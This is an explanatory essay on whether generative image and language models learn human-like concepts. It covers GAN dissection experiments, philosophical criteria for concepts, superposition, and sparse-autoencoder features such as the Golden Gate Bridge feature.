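# Do generative models learn human concepts, and what would that show about general intelligence?

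## The claim and the terms it uses

A generative model is a neural network that produces new data, such as images, text or video, resembling the examples it was trained on. Engineers don't usually give it a list of the categories that people use, so researchers have asked whether it develops something like them anyway. The question reached a wide public in January 2019 through an MIT Technology Review article, *A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees into concepts*, whose full headline added "just like we do". The article covered an experiment on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a kind of image generator. David Bau, then a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues had found groups of parts inside these networks that corresponded to trees, grass, walls and doors.

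Bau's remarks were strong but narrower than the headline. He told the reporter that the networks were learning "concepts very closely reminiscent of concepts that humans have given words to". He also thought that "certain aspects of common sense" were emerging. The evidence for this came mostly from how the generator placed doors. It put a Georgian-style door on a Georgian brick building, a stone door on a Gothic one, and no door in the sky. The reporter inferred that deep learning might come closer to the workings of the brain than people had thought, but added that this was "still nowhere near any form of human-level intelligence".

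Similar reports still appear. CGTN (2026) described CATS Net, a network Chinese scientists built to form concepts from raw sensory data, and reported that its "conceptual space" aligned closely with human cognition in brain-imaging studies.

The 2019 article says that a GAN "knows" where doors go and that it "refused" to paint one in the sky. Some researchers object to all such language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, cites Goddu and colleagues, who hold that crediting AI systems with even partial human-like knowledge is "misguided and downright dangerous" because it leads people to misjudge the technology's limits. It also cites van Rooij and Guest, who call current AI systems "decoys" for psychologists because success at a task is easy to mistake for evidence of human-like cognition. Given these objections, "the network has the concept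 of a tree" needs a meaning that an experiment could contradict, though the objections don't show that Bau was wrong.

### How engineers train the models

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a contest between two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an image $x$, which may be a photograph from the training set or a product of the generator, and outputs $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. Training pushes one quantity in two directions:

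$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Each adjustment to the discriminator raises this quantity by pushing scores up for photographs and down for fakes. Each adjustment to the generator lowers it by making fakes score higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. They prove that, given unlimited capacity, the optimum is where the fakes follow exactly the same distribution as the photographs and the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time. This guarantee does not extend to real networks. The only labels are "real" and "generated", and nobody labels what a photograph shows, such as a tree. The generator receives only random numbers and corrections that come through the discriminator. It never receives a photograph, so the 2019 article is imprecise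 when it describes the researchers as "feeding it various photos".

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this simple task can yield high-quality images. Their procedure takes a training image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random from 1 to 1,000, and mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

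The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. At the first step the picture is barely grainy, and at the last it keeps less than one per cent of its original strength. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture and the step number and has to output the noise. Its error is the squared distance between the true noise and its guess, averaged over images, steps and noise:

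$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and runs the network 1,000 times, each time subtracting a portion of the noise it predicts and, except at the final step, adding a little fresh noise. The network can predict the noise in a badly degraded picture of a church only to the extent that it has learned what pictures of churches tend to look like. But the formula compares only numbers and has no term for whether the church's tower looks like a tower. Noise prediction remains a standard choice, and *Generative Models* (2026), a technical overview, says it produces better images than predicting the cleaned-up picture directly.

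Language models have the shortest recipe. The training program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th token of a text, training lowers the log loss

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. After "the robin built its", a model pays for having rated "nest" as unlikely. No entry anywhere in the formula records that a robin is a bird. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 in this way, with 175 billion adjustable numbers and a window of 2,048 tokens. They found that it could then translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Developers of today's chatbots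 add later stages, including training on people's ratings of answers, and those stages do bring in human preferences directly.

So "without being told" is accurate about the objective, since none of the three basic objectives mentions a human category, but it is only partly accurate about the data. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which reports the experiment covered in the 2019 article, trained each generator on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens. People had named and sorted the photographs by scene beforehand, though nobody had labelled the objects inside them. Image generators that work from a written prompt also learn from captions, and a language model learns entirely from words that people already use to divide up the world.

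### What a concept is for

Philosophers don't agree on what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main options. A concept may be a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language. It may be an ability, so that having the concept CAT amounts to telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. Or it may be an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. The choice affects how one looks for concepts in an image generator. Someone who takes concepts to be representations will want to examine the inside of the network, while someone who takes them to be abilities may be content to test what it does. These approaches can give different answers, as an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows. It may make good sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, although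 its programmers know that no part of it has that content.

There is more agreement on what concepts do. They sort things, and they let a thinker apply what she knows to the things she has sorted. The encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) uses birds as an example. Someone who classes an animal as a bird can expect that it may fly off, and if she learns that birds have feathers, she can store that fact under the concept. Sorting alone isn't enough for having a concept. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but they needn't have any representation of those sounds that they could use in deliberate thinking. What people know about a category can also overrule how a thing looks. Children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. A generative model could draw flawless skunks without having anything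 inside it that corresponds to that judgment.

Shea's own definition is demanding because it requires concepts to be elements of deliberate conscious thought that can be recombined. On a widely held version of the recombination requirement, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Shea's definition would probably rule out concepts in an image generator before any experiment was run.

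The philosopher Timo Freiesleben takes a more practical approach in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He sets aside the nature of concepts and starts from their roles. A concept applies to some things and not to others, as "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London. Having a concept also means being able to perform certain tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. This comes in degrees, so she may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This standard is easy to meet, and the concepts that meet it change over time. "Smartphone" meets it today but didn't a century ago, so a match with human concepts need not be a match with anything innate or universal.

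The word "representation", applied to a network, means the pattern of numbers inside it that stands for an input or for the output in progress. Freiesleben gives two conditions for saying that a part $U$ of a model represents a learned concept $C$:

1. Coactivation: $U$ becomes active when the model receives instances of $C$.
2. Functional role: removing or manipulating $U$ takes away or changes the role that $C$ plays in the model's prediction.

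A part of a model that represents addition would be active whenever the model adds, and without it the model would fail at sums it could do before. Both conditions must hold, because a part can be active alongside a concept without representing it. If every basketball in a set of test pictures is orange, a part that a researcher identifies as representing "basketball" may actually represent "orange". Freiesleben also points to cases in which researchers removed neurons that seemed to carry a meaningful concept and saw little or no effect on performance. Testing whether a part represents a concept requires an intervention, which means changing the part and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

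Freiesleben wrote the conditions for models that receive an instance and predict something about it, so they need some adapting for a GAN, which receives random numbers. The natural reading is that the part should be active when, and preferably where, the output contains a tree, and that forcing it off should remove the tree and leave the building. Freiesleben expects more of generative models than of classifiers because he thinks producing a scene takes more concepts than labelling one. He means "represents" in the sense in which the letter $m$ represents mass in Newton's laws, so a network could satisfy both conditions without thinking about anything.

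### Four standards of evidence

An experimenter testing whether a model has learned a concept might look for an identifiable internal part, human-like judgments, correct inference about the world, or correct use in new cases. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. *The Generative AI Paradox* describes generative models of the early 2020s that could produce in seconds output that would challenge an expert, but also made basic errors of understanding that few non-experts would make.

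Bau's tree units are evidence that the model has an internal part corresponding to trees. When switching the units on and off adds and removes trees, the link is more than a correlation. But that doesn't show how the part relates to the rest of the model, such as whether the model represents trees as more similar to bushes than to lampposts.

To study that second matter, experimenters give people and a model the same items, ask which are alike or which name fits, and count how often the answers agree. Such agreement is usually called representational alignment, which has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human goals or values. People don't fully agree with one another either, so their agreement among themselves (the human ceiling) is the highest score one can expect of a model. But people and a model can give the same answers for different reasons. A model might tell sweaters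 from shoes by the texture of the fabric while people go by the shape, and on ordinary photographs nobody would notice. Sometimes the difference does show, as in a well-known case reproduced by Freiesleben, where noise too faint for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

The doors were supposed to show inference about the world. People who know that a virus causes the runny nose in flu can infer much that they couldn't learn from a list of symptoms. Such inference is hard to separate from association. Suppose people with more pets repay their loans more often. A model that has learned this pattern may approve an applicant because she has bought a bird, and Freiesleben cites work in which buying a bird did change the decision. The association may predict repayment quite well in the data, but buying a bird doesn't make anyone more creditworthy.

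Testing use in new cases is like testing the child with unfamiliar sums. It exposes a model such as the classifier, also in Freiesleben, that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. That classifier could score well until it was shown a husky in snow. Brown and colleagues tried a verbal version of the test on GPT-3, which showed some skill at using a new word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. With language models, it is hard to know what counts as new. Brown and colleagues checked whether their test questions were in the web text they used to train GPT-3, and for a few datasets they withheld or flagged the results.

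### The argument to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. The argument that connects it with the 2019 headline is short:

1. General intelligence requires concepts like those that people have.
2. Generative models acquire such concepts.
3. Therefore generative models are steps toward artificial general intelligence.

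Similar ideas were circulating before the headline. In 2016 OpenAI's *Generative models* called these models one of the most promising routes to programs that can analyse and understand the world's data, and illustrated the intuition with a line from the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Freiesleben describes a related argument that he finds common among machine-learning researchers but doesn't trust. The argument is that networks now perform tasks that only people could perform before, and people rely on concepts for those tasks, so the networks must have developed the same concepts. This would establish premise 2 by inferring concepts from performance without looking for them, whereas the four standards are ways to check for them.

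Some arguments that generative models could lead to AGI don't depend on the models having human-like concepts. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates environments a user can move through, they called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". By world models they meant systems that simulate how an environment will change and how an agent's actions will affect it. According to the abstract of a later NeurIPS keynote, *Genie 3*, this is because such models supply an unlimited range of simulated environments for training AI agents. That argument doesn't need premise 2, and it could hold even if the categories inside Genie 3 were nothing like ours.

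## Objects inside an image-generating adversarial network

A generator that draws a tree must hold the information for that tree somewhere in its internal values, because the picture has no other source. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues assumed this and asked how the network encodes the information. A tree might depend on thousands of units whose roles change from picture to picture. Or a small set of units might correspond to trees in every picture and matter little for anything else. Only the second case would mean that the network divides a scene into objects.

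The networks were Progressive GANs, a type that starts its training on small pictures and works up to larger ones. They consist of convolutional layers, which apply the same calculation at every position in a picture. Cutting such a network after one of its layers gives an early part $h$, which receives the random numbers $z$, and a late part $f$, which finishes the picture $x$:

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r)$$

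Here $r$ is the representation at the cut. In the layers the researchers studied most, $r$ consists of 512 grids of numbers, one for each unit. Each grid is a rough map of the picture. A high number in the grid's upper left corner means the unit is strongly active for the upper left part of the picture.

### Matching units with objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had developed the matching method for image classifiers. In the version for generators, the researchers let the network make a picture and enlarge one unit's grid to the picture's size. They keep only the positions where the unit's activity exceeds a threshold $t$, which leaves a mask. A second network, a segmenter that learned from photographs with human labels, marks the pixels that show, say, a table. The score of unit $u$ for category $c$ is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two regions:

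$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\lvert (r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x) \rvert}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\lvert (r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x) \rvert}$$

The arrow marks the enlarged grid, and $s_c(x)$ is the region the segmenter assigns to the category. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one, with both counts averaged over many pictures. A score of 1 means the regions coincide, and 0 means they never overlap. The researchers use a separate set of pictures to choose the threshold that makes the mask as informative as possible about where the category appears.

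In a hypothetical image of 100 by 100 pixels, the segmenter marks 2,000 pixels as table, the unit's mask covers 1,800, and 960 pixels belong to both. The union is 2,000 + 1,800 − 960 = 2,840 pixels, so the IoU is 960/2,840, or about 0.34, the same score as a table unit that the researchers singled out in a dining-room generator. In the example, the mask covers a little under half of the table, and a little over half of the mask lies on the table. Part of the mismatch may be due to the coarse grid, which can't follow the outline of a table leg.

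The variety of this unit's tables impressed the researchers. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and the only obvious thing they had in common was that they were tables. A unit that responded only to brown wood would not match such varied tables. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and a layer of a living-room generator had 65 sofa units, one with an IoU of 0.29.

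The threshold for counting a unit as a match was much lower, at an IoU above 0.05. For the counts by type of scene, the mask and the segmentation also had to agree on more than 75 per cent of the pixels. Neither requirement is strict when the object is common. Suppose that tables fill a tenth of all pixels and that a unit's mask also covers a tenth, placed at random. The two overlap on 1 per cent of the pixels and together cover 19 per cent. The IoU is then 0.053 and the agreement is 82 per cent, so a unit unrelated to tables meets both requirements. In practice the test did separate some layers from others, so it gave some information, but a count of matching units is weaker evidence than the high-scoring examples.

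In a generator of living-room images with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts. From layer 10 on, units matched materials, edges and colours. Objects therefore appear midway between the random input and the output pixels, which is roughly what one would expect if the network determined the contents of the scene before it produced the surfaces.

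The categories also depend on the kind of scene. A kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, while a conference-room generator had separate units for a person's head and body. As training went on, more units matched objects, and the matches improved. Bau and colleagues also compared variants of the training method. Giving the discriminator statistics about whole batches of pictures made the results more realistic and raised the number of kinds of objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40 per cent. The comparison covered very few models, but it suggests that units for objects are associated with better pictures.

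### Switching units off and on

Overlap shows only coactivation. To test whether the units also have a functional role, Bau and colleagues forced sets of them off and on. Forcing a set $U$ off (ablation) means setting its numbers to zero, which gives an altered picture $x_a$. Forcing it on (insertion) means setting them to a fixed high value, the average that these units reach where the object is present, which gives a picture $x_i$. The average causal effect of the set on category $c$ is

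$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where the average runs over random inputs $z$ and locations $P$. The researchers divide the result by the share of pixels that the category normally takes up, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones. Suppose trees normally cover 10 per cent of the pixels, 25 per cent after insertion and 3 per cent after ablation. The raw difference is 0.22 and the adjusted effect is 2.2.

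Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers had to find the right set. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Instead, they gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1, initially proportional to its IoU score, and adjusted the coefficients step by step to increase the causal effect. A penalty on high coefficients favoured small sets. They then kept the 20 units with the highest coefficients.

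In the conference-room generator, switching off 20 units removed most of the people from 1,000 random pictures. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or most of the windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser and rarely disappeared. The type of scene also mattered, since windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows only shrank, or something similar, such as a painting, replaced them.

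Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the training pictures always include it. A conference room has chairs by definition, and modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows. Another possible explanation is that switching off 20 units is not enough. They used 20 units for every category to compare them on equal terms. If a generator spreads chairs over 60 units, switching off 20 will only thin them out. The 31 table units in the dining-room generator already exceed that number. The 20-unit comparison can't distinguish these explanations, but they predict different results for larger sets.

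The doors in the press report come from the insertion experiments. The researchers took 20 door units in the fourth layer of a church generator and forced them on at a single location. On a building, this produced a door that suited the wall in size, orientation and style. If there was already a door there, it grew. Nothing happened in the sky or on a tree. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, add that windows were particularly good places to add a door.

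Bau and colleagues also followed the signal through the network. The same small change in layer 4 grew in the later layers, peaking at layer 12, and its effect on the final features was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers combine the door signal with whatever surrounds it. The researchers describe a veto by later layers, but list as unanswered questions why a door can't go in the sky and how the network suppresses the signal.

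Until we know why the generator doesn't draw doors in the sky, the experiment is weak evidence of common sense. A network that represented buildings as things people enter would keep doors out of the sky. So would a network whose training photographs only showed doors in walls, if its later layers had never learned to turn door signals into door pixels without wall signals nearby. The experiment does show that the generator uses context when it draws a door, so it has more than a stock of door pictures.

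### What the method can and can't find

"Just like we do" is a claim about the whole way the network divides up the world, and dissection isn't suited to testing it. The segmenter's list covers 336 object classes, 29 parts and 25 materials, all categories that people had already named. The researchers added the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects. The method can therefore only find matches with human categories, and a unit that specializes in something else gets a poor score or a wrong label. For example, one unit in a living-room generator responded consistently to letterboxing (the white stripes above and below a picture of the wrong format), which the segmenter had no label for.

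Comparing the automatic labels with human ones gives some idea of how reliable they are. For each of the 512 units in the fourth layer of a living-room generator, five to nine workers looked at the image patches where the unit was most active and described them in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". The automatic method confidently labeled 154 of these 201 units. Its label matched the workers' word for 104 of them, and most of the others were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second group of workers accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate.

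So the automatic labels are good where they exist. But people could not agree on a name for 311 of the 512 units, about 61 per cent, even though this layer was one of the richest in objects. Some of these units may respond to several unrelated things, others may respond to something quite regular that has no common word, and some may do very little. Asking people for a word doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The result suggests that a large minority of the units in this layer correspond to categories that people name readily.

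The human names can be wrong too. Workers named one unit "sofa" after seeing its 20 strongest pictures, but over a sample of 1,000 pictures it was mostly active on ceilings. The segmenter also makes mistakes when the pictures are bad. It labeled parts of distorted bedrooms from an older type of generator as sky, ground and buildings. The researchers removed most of these labels by setting aside the units behind the least realistic pictures.

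Other units had a clear causal role but corresponded to visible flaws instead of objects, so the generator organises scenes partly by features that people don't use. Bau and colleagues found 20 of these units in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures that activated each unit most strongly. When they switched the units off, human judges preferred the repaired pictures 72.4 per cent of the time. Switching off 20 random units gave a figure of 49.9 per cent, no better than chance.

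People rely on objects when they judge these pictures. Kallmayer and Võ (2024), in *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, mixed 150 pictures from five of the pretrained indoor generators with real photographs and showed them for 50 or 500 milliseconds. Fifty participants judged whether each picture was real, and 44 others named the type of room. Judgments of realism depended on anchor objects, such as a sink, which indicate where smaller objects like a toothbrush are likely to be. Naming the room depended mainly on diagnostic objects, whose presence reveals the type of scene. The generators therefore have units for the kind of thing people use to make sense of a room, but the experiment did not test whether the generators use objects in the same two ways.

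### Objects that the generators leave out

A list of the objects a generator has units for can't show which objects it has failed to learn. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for these by comparing generated pictures with the training photographs. They ran a segmenter over 10,000 of each and counted how many pixels it assigned to each of 336 object classes in every picture. If curtains take up a much smaller share of the pixels in generated bedrooms than in real ones, the generator is leaving out curtains.

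To sum up all classes in one number, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ are the average pixel counts in the generated and training pictures, and the matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ record how the counts vary, separately and together. The first term grows when a generator draws too much or too little of something. The second grows when the counts vary in the wrong way, even if they are right on average, for example if cushions turn up without beds. A generator that matched the training averages and matrices exactly would score 0.

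The distance, which measures how well a generator reproduces the contents of a room, fell nineteenfold within a few generations of GANs, from 428.4 for WGAN-GP to 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differ by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance was well above what sampling noise would produce. WGAN-GP, the oldest design, drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those about right but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

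The statistics might show too few people only because the generator renders them so badly that the segmenter misses them. To rule this out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs of people and searched for the nearest picture the generator could make. Searching through the whole network worked poorly, so they searched over the numbers at an intermediate layer and ran only the later layers. Those layers can produce everything the full generator can and possibly more, so if they can't produce a figure in the foreground, neither can the full generator. The search recovered the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so a large mismatch with a photograph was unlikely to be caused by a poor search.

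The church generator left large human figures out of its reconstructions entirely, rather than smearing them or drawing them badly, so the scene looked as if nobody had been standing there. It also dropped fences, and its random pictures had too few cars. When the researchers gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, its closest reconstruction resembled a bed with a white sheet.

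Leaving people out fits the training objective, which rewards realistic pictures, not complete ones. The generator can make a convincing church without visitors, whereas drawing them badly would make the picture look fake. Difficulty seems to be part of the explanation, but the researchers couldn't say why the church generator neglected people and not fountains, which are rarer in the training photographs. Not all scene generators leave people out, since the conference-room generator has units for heads and bodies. Still, the result counts against the headline, because people are an important category to a human looking at a churchyard, and the generator could do without them.

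### Categories without language

Despite its gaps, the generator has units for tables, although nobody gave it the word. Ezequiel López-Rubio, who works in both computer science and the philosophy of science, draws on this in *Throwing light on black boxes* to argue that visual categories can arise without language and without human instruction about them. He is careful about the word "concept" and writes about what he calls a natural visual category, a class of possible visual stimuli whose associated concept is useful for human thinking. The door category, for example, contains all possible views of doors, and its boundaries are blurred.

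López-Rubio argues by elimination. The objective refers only to whole scenes, not to the objects in them. The convolutional design builds in one assumption, that the same thing may appear at different places in a picture, but this applies to all objects alike. The learning rule only reduces error. Yet the same design and learning rule produce tables after training on kitchens, beds after training on bedrooms and trees after training on parks. The pictures are the only thing the engineers changed between these cases, so he concludes that the categories come from the pictures. He infers that many of them are "universal and not arbitrary". Since the generator contains no symbols or grammar, he also infers that the categories don't depend on the syntax of language.

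A system without words developed units that correspond to tables, so words aren't necessary for developing such units. This modest conclusion about language is sound, and it bears on the view that a learner needs sentences, or an inner language, before it can group very different-looking tables together. It doesn't follow that children acquire the category in this way. López-Rubio's claim about the human brain is conditional on artificial networks being good models of it, and he leaves open whether they are.

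The word "universal" is harder to defend. López-Rubio considers whether the researchers might have deceived themselves, and answers that independent human judges largely agreed with the labels. This agreement shows that the labels fit the matched units, but it can't show that a network left to itself learns mainly human categories, because the researchers were looking for human categories from the start and most of the units in the human check had no agreed name. People had also chosen and sorted the photographs, so the data already reflected human categories. Freiesleben credits López-Rubio with seeing more clearly than the original experimenters how human bias enters the labelling, but notes that López-Rubio leaves aside whether the categories are proper concepts, with standards of correctness that different people share.

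### The dispute over single units

Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn some human concepts but doubts that they keep them in individual units. His figures come from the 2017 dissection of image classifiers, not the GAN study. The best example units there had an IoU of about 0.30, which he describes as a match of only 30 per cent. A unit needed only 0.04 to count as a detector. Even in ResNet, by his account the most interpretable of the classifiers, few units reached this minimum, and only about a quarter of the labelled concepts had a detector. Yet up to 37 units matched the single concept "airplane".

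His reading of the scores is a little harsh. When two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.30 means that each covers about 46 per cent of the other. He also complains that the threshold of 0.04 came without explanation, but Bau and colleagues did give a reason, which is that the ranking of the networks stays the same at other thresholds. That is a good defence of comparisons between networks, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular unit with a score of 0.04 represents lamps, so his complaint is still right about claims of that kind.

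Bau and colleagues had a better argument than the raw scores. If concepts lay in every direction of a network's representation, any mixture of units would match them as well as single units do. They tested this on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, by replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures. They used a rotation, which loses no information and which the rest of the network can undo exactly. The mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original units had. A longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes more generally that the units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes.

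So the match between units and concepts isn't an accident. But the rotated network classifies pictures exactly as well as before, so its performance doesn't depend on the match. Freiesleben supports this point with experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who discouraged units from specialising in one class during training and found that performance could even improve. He also cites follow-up work in which removing units from classifiers had little effect on overall performance. It lowered performance on the affected classes by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. He expects that ResNet would recognise airplanes nearly as well with all 37 airplane units removed, but this is an extrapolation.

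The overlap is no better in generators, at 0.34 for the showcase table unit and a minimum of 0.05, and the redundancy is just as marked, with 65 units for sofas. The GAN study best answers the objection about function, because switching off 4 per cent of a layer's units removed most of the people from the conference rooms. Freiesleben calls the study "a strong step in the right direction" for examining what units do under manipulation.

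The study still doesn't meet the challenge at the end of his paper, which is to find a network in which individual units meet both of his conditions for representing a human concept. The study instead relies on sets of 20 units in the generator, which work for people, curtains and windows but only partly for tables and chairs. This shortfall matters less for whether the network has the category at all, because a representation doesn't have to fit into one unit. A set of 20 is already a crude combination of units, and later researchers stopped focusing on single units and searched for directions that run across many of them.

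## Concept features in language and diffusion models

The activity of a layer can be described as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A weighted mixture of units is a direction in this space, which need not line up with any one unit's axis. Researchers looking for concepts in current models mostly look for such directions, which they call features.

Researchers moved away from single units partly because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such units polysemantic. Some neurons in image models respond to one clear property, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in large language models. Directions had worked better. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen".

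### More features than units

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store more than two features if the directions interfere a little. This is superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose a network places them at equal angles:

$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{green} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad \text{blue} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

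The network reads off a colour by multiplying each unit's activation by that colour's number for the unit, adding the two products, and setting a negative result to zero. When only red is present, this correctly gives 1 for red and 0 for the others. Red and green together produce the activation (0.5, 0.87), from which red and green each read as 0.5. All three together cancel out, giving the same activation as no colour. The arrangement therefore works only if the colours seldom occur together. Neither unit stands for a single colour. The first unit's value, for example, changes with all three.

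Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold many more features. Most sentences and pictures contain very few of the things they could contain, so real data should favour superposition too. However, Elhage and colleagues think it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

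The rotation test on AlexNet seems to show the opposite, since single units there matched far more concepts than random mixtures did. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that single axes of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a language model reads and adds to, were no easier to interpret than random directions. Elhage and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. A convolutional layer passes each unit's value separately through a non-linear step, which makes training more likely to align features with single units. The residual stream has no such step, so its axes are arbitrary.

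### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a model's directions, so researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that they train on recorded activations from the model. It learns a dictionary with many more directions than the layer has units, and rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, which is never negative and usually zero, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training lowers the loss

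$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

If the dictionary is the three colour directions, with $b = 0$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and an activation of (2, 0), then two parts red reproduce the activation exactly. Three parts red, one part green and one part blue also reproduce it, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the one with a single colour. Using 1.95 parts red would give a slightly lower total, with an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder understate the strength of the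 features it finds. Some later designs drop the penalty, keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the others to zero.

This loss uses no human categories, but the dictionary entries are also unlabeled, so somebody has to look at the inputs that activate an entry and decide what it stands for.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2023 the method had worked on small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. In the largest dictionary,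 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and about 12 million were active at least once.

One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones were on references to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on activations from text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. Many features in the study responded to the same concept in several languages.

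The feature is active when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up, and changing it changes what the model writes, which roughly meets Freiesleben's two conditions. But forcing the feature far above its normal range shows only that it can make Claude mention the bridge. Testing whether Claude relies on it to answer an ordinary question about San Francisco would require removing it and checking whether the answer gets worse. Templeton and colleagues also chose which features to showcase based on how easy they were to interpret.

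To check a feature's description, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it fitted about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature. The description fitted all the texts with the strongest activations. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they can be high even for an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and in many settings the features scored about as well as features from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "bridge" and a second model can describe it correctly.

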